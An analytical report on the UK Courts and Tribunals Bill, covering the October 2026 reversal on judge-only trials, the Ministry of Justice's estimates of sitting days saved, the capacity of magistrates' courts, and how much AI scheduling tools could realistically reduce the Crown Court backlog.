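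The ministry expected the division to save 5,000 sitting days a year, assuming that trials without a jury take 20 per cent less time. The 20 per cent figure came mainly from a workshop at which experienced court staff suggested savings of between 10 and 30 per cent. Leveson thought 20 per cent was very conservative. If the number of days saved changes in proportion to the time saved per trial, the workshop's range implies a saving of 2,500 to 7,500 days a year.

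Opponents thought the saving was too small to justify the change. The Criminal Bar Association's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) put it at about 3.5 per cent of the Crown Court's workload, which matches the ministry's 5,000 days. It also cited a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from the Institute for Government, a think tank. The association said rape complainants who now wait a year might wait about a week less. That fits the lower estimate better, since 3.5 per cent of a year is nearly two weeks.

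The barristers also objected on principle, arguing that juries reflect modern society in a way judges don't, that discussion among jurors exposes prejudice, and that the public has more confidence in jury verdicts. The legal charity JUSTICE warned in *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* of risks to jury trials, appeals and access to justice where the government went further than Leveson. Ministers replied that judges in the new division would have to give reasons for their verdicts, which juries do not. Those reasons would help a defendant who wants to appeal, but they don't answer the argument about prejudice.

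### The reversal of 4 October

On 4 October 2026 Alex Norris, Lammy's successor, dropped the Bench Division. In the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), he said he had "heard the strength of feeling" about it. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) also linked the decision to the backlash.

Norris also gave a practical reason, saying judge-only trials would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed down the other reforms (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*).

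The ministry's figures partly support this. It had not expected any of the reforms to start before the end of March 2028, partly because changes to computer systems could take a year after the Bill became law. The remaining measures should save roughly 22,000 days a year. If dropping the division let them start a year sooner, the days gained would offset more than four years of the savings the division would have made. But the announcement gave no start date beyond a promise of "far earlier", and the courts will still need new systems for the remaining measures.

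### What is left in the Bill?

The figures below are the Ministry of Justice's February estimates for 2028/29, with the position after the reversal.

| Measure | Change in Crown Court sitting days needed | Position after 4 October |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, not defendants, choose where to hear mid-level cases | −16,000 | Kept |
| Magistrates can pass sentences of up to 18 months | −8,000 | Kept |
| Judge-alone trials where the likely sentence is three years or less | −5,000 | Dropped |
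| Limits on appeals from magistrates' courts | −500 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Judge-alone trials for long, technical fraud cases | −200 | Kept |
| Cases that return to the Crown Court for appeal or sentence | +1,000 | Depends on the measures above |
| Overlap between measures | +2,500 | Depends on the measures above |
| Total, using unrounded figures | −27,000 | About −22,000 without the Bench Division |

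The Bench Division attracted much of the opposition but accounted for less than a fifth of the expected saving. The largest saving comes from ending the defendant's right to choose the Crown Court, which also reduces the number of jury trials. The ministry estimated that about 5,500 cases a year that would have had a jury would stay in magistrates' courts, and that a judge alone would hear another 4,000 in the Crown Court. Norris's decision restores juries in nearly all of those 4,000 cases, but the 5,500 in magistrates' courts would still be heard without one.

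The Ministry of Justice was accurate when it said on 12 October that juries would continue to hear almost all Crown Court cases. It must have meant those that go to trial, since most defendants plead guilty. But thousands of defendants who now get a jury would no longer reach the Crown Court.

The estimate for the largest saving is also uncertain. The ministry assumed that defendants choose the Crown Court in about 30 per cent of the mid-level cases that go there. The records don't show why about 15 per cent of these cases went to the Crown Court, so the true share could be from 27 to 45 per cent. The saving could be about 10 per cent smaller than the ministry expected, or up to 50 per cent larger.

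The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. MPs finished their work on it on 13 October, and the House of Lords held its main debate on 27 October, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). Peers examined the Bill in detail on 10 and 16 November, and on 1 December they reached the report stage, when they can vote on further changes. Before the Bill can become law, the Lords must hold a third reading and the two Houses must agree on any changes. The government promised to add a duty to the Bill to consider how the reforms affect ethnic minorities, with an independent reviewer leading the work.

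### What does the reversal do to the forecast?

The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) page lists an October appendix to the impacts factsheet and a November paper on the magistrates' courts. The February figures already allow a rough estimate of the reversal's cost.

Losing 5,000 days a year from April 2028 to March 2035 would total 35,000 days. The ministry had also counted on saving a one-off 3,500 days by moving people already waiting for a jury trial to trial by a judge alone. Its forecasts assume that about two extra days of court time remove one case from the backlog, so losing both savings would mean about 19,000 fewer cases removed. The number could be smaller because some of the cases in the Bench Division's estimate overlapped with other measures.

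On this estimate, investment and the remaining reforms would leave a backlog of 100,000 to 105,000 in 2035, compared with the 87,000 Lammy announced. If the courts also achieved the full 10 per cent efficiency gain, the backlog would be 60,000 to 70,000. These figures are illustrations based on the February model, not a ministry forecast. They would be lower if fewer cases arrived than the model assumes, or if the reforms started early.

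Norris still says the backlog will begin to fall during this Parliament, which must end by the summer of 2029. The model's results support his claim, provided the reforms start in time. In the original forecast, the backlog fell by about 14,000 in the first year, mainly because 25,000 fewer cases a year would reach the Crown Court. The drop in cases comes from the two largest measures, which Norris kept.

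### Can the magistrates' courts take the extra cases?

Magistrates' courts would have to hear those 25,000 cases, which the Ministry of Justice expects to take 8,500 more sitting days a year. These courts already have a growing backlog, and the ministry predicts that it will double over the next few years.

The Institute for Government's *Beyond reasonable doubt?*, the most detailed outside review of the plan, called the ministry's modelling approach sound but some of its assumptions "highly uncertain", especially the one about how many serious cases magistrates will keep. The ministry assumed that magistrates would hear 85 to 95 per cent of trials with an expected sentence of under two years. But after they gained the power in late 2024 to pass sentences of up to 12 months, they passed only about 30 per cent of sentences between six and 12 months. Some of those cases had started before the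 change, so the true share is probably higher. If magistrates keep sending most of the more serious cases to the Crown Court, the savings will be smaller than forecast.

The ministry also assumed that the average magistrates' trial would take four hours, less than half as long as a typical mid-level Crown Court trial. Fewer defendants qualify for legal aid in magistrates' courts, and hearings tend to take longer when people represent themselves. According to the institute, each hour added to the average trial would reduce the overall saving by more than a percentage point.

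Recruiting enough magistrates is another problem. The government wants 21,000 by 2029, up from 14,576 in April 2024. It needs about 6,400 more, plus replacements for everyone who leaves, but it appointed only about 2,900 in the four years before the assessment.

MPs on the Justice Committee raised the same concern in June in *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). They were "not convinced" that magistrates' courts could cope, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Justice Committee questions capacity of Magistrates’ Courts*. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reported that the committee welcomed the October reversal but said ministers still had to show they could deliver their plan to expand these courts.

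Moving cases from the Crown Court to magistrates' courts can still be worthwhile, because magistrates' courts usually finish a case faster. But if the cases then wait in a backlog there, the Crown Court figures will improve more than the experience of victims and defendants. The transfers would also require more prison van journeys.

### When does a saved hour complete another case?

AI can save a lot of working time without reducing the backlog. Saved time lets courts complete more cases only if it frees a judge, a courtroom and lawyers at the same time, for long enough to hear another case, and saving an hour of typing in a probation office doesn't do that.

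If an AI summary saves a judge an hour of evening reading, the judge may be better prepared or less tired the next day, but the court still sits for the same hours. The saved hour would help to complete a case only if the judge used it for another hearing and a courtroom and lawyers were available.

Saving time during a trial comes closer to reducing the backlog. If live transcripts cut 15 minutes a day from the three-day trial in the pub case, it would finish 45 minutes early. The court could use that time for a short sentencing hearing if one were ready to start, but otherwise the courtroom would be empty for the rest of the afternoon. Over a 20-day trial, the same daily saving would be five hours, which is more than an average sitting day, and the court could give that whole day to another case.

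The plan can reduce the backlog most by filling gaps in the court schedule. If a defendant pleads guilty on the first morning of a three-day trial and J-AI finds another trial that is ready, the court can use the nearly three free days to complete that case. This is a gain only if staff would have left the courtroom empty without the software.

The time saved also depends on which hearings get shorter. According to the Ministry of Justice, only 12 per cent of the cases the Crown Court completes have a jury trial, but these cases take 64 per cent of its hearing time. Cutting their hearing time by 5 per cent would free about 3 per cent of the total, while the same percentage cut in all other cases would free less than 2 per cent.

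### What would a 1 or 5 per cent gain achieve?

The Crown Court completed 114,406 cases in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice (2026), which has since revised the figure up by 84. With 111,250 sitting days funded for 2025/26, that is about 1.03 cases per day. The two figures cover slightly different 12-month periods, but the rate is close enough for an illustration:

Extra cases = sitting days × cases completed per day × percentage gain

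A 1 per cent gain would mean about 1,140 more cases completed a year (111,250 × 1.03 × 0.01), and a 5 per cent gain would mean about 5,720.

This probably overstates the effect on the backlog. The average includes many quick guilty pleas, while the ministry expects courts to use extra time mainly for the long, complex trials already waiting. The ministry's forecasts imply a slower rate. Between 2031 and 2035, a 10 per cent efficiency gain removes about 6,000 cases a year from the backlog, or about 600 for each percentage point.

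| Efficiency gain (illustration) | Extra time per courtroom per day | Extra cases a year at the average rate | Extra cases a year at the rate implied by the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 minutes | 1,140 | 600 |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 5,720 | 3,000 |

A 1 per cent gain is two minutes a day, but courts can't complete cases in separate two-minute pieces, so it is more useful to count the gain in full days. Each of the 77 Crown Court centres would gain about 14 days a year, or a little over one a month. A 5 per cent gain would mean about six days a month.

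The backlog grew by almost 6,000 cases in 2025. At the average rate, a 5 per cent gain would nearly have stopped that growth, while a 1 per cent gain would have made little difference. If new cases otherwise matched completions, cutting the backlog from 80,829 cases in June 2026 to its level at the end of 2019 would take about 37 years with a 1 per cent gain and between seven and eight years with a 5 per cent gain. At the slower rate, both would take roughly twice as long.

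AI scheduling could plausibly raise completions by about 1 per cent if it works well. Preventing every postponement caused by poor scheduling would have added only about 2 per cent to completions in 2024, so a 1 per cent gain would require software to prevent half of them. A 5 per cent gain would also need other improvements, such as earlier guilty pleas, shorter trials or better-prepared cases. AI might help with some of those, as would case co-ordinators and more lawyers. The ministry's assumption of 10 per cent looks ambitious for the whole efficiency programme and far too high for AI alone.

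### Does efficiency depend on reform?

The ministry's figures support Leveson's view that efficiency measures alone are not enough. With demand at 139,000 days and capacity at 117,000, the court would have to become about 19 per cent more productive just to keep the backlog from growing, nearly twice the gain the ministry hopes for.

Leveson said that the courts would not achieve the full efficiency gains without urgent structural reform. An overloaded court that receives fewer cases should spend less time rescheduling them and have fewer late guilty pleas.

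The Institute for Government expects the reforms to slow down attempts to improve productivity, at least at first, because large reforms take up managers' time and disrupt the work. Many criminal lawyers also fiercely oppose the changes, and some might leave for better-paid work, worsening the shortage of advocates. The institute thinks poor productivity is a bigger problem than the number of cases. After allowing for complexity, the Crown Court received about as many cases in 2024 as in 2016, but in 2016 it completed more than it received.

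It also suggested smaller changes. Ending the right to choose the Crown Court, without letting magistrates impose longer sentences, would still cut demand by about 10 per cent. Parliament could reduce the maximum penalties for some offences so that only magistrates' courts could hear them, or judges could give a larger discount for guilty pleas in those courts. Liverpool's practice of bringing forward trials likely to end in a late plea might encourage early pleas as much as the Bench Division would have.

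Norris's decision removes the most complicated reform and one of those lawyers most disliked, so it should reduce the disruption that worried the institute. It also leaves less room for error, because the remaining measures would bring demand down to about 117,000 days a year, almost exactly what the ministry expects the court to manage. If both estimates are right, the backlog would stop growing but wouldn't shrink without efficiency gains. Each 1 per cent gain would then remove roughly 600 to 1,100 cases a year.
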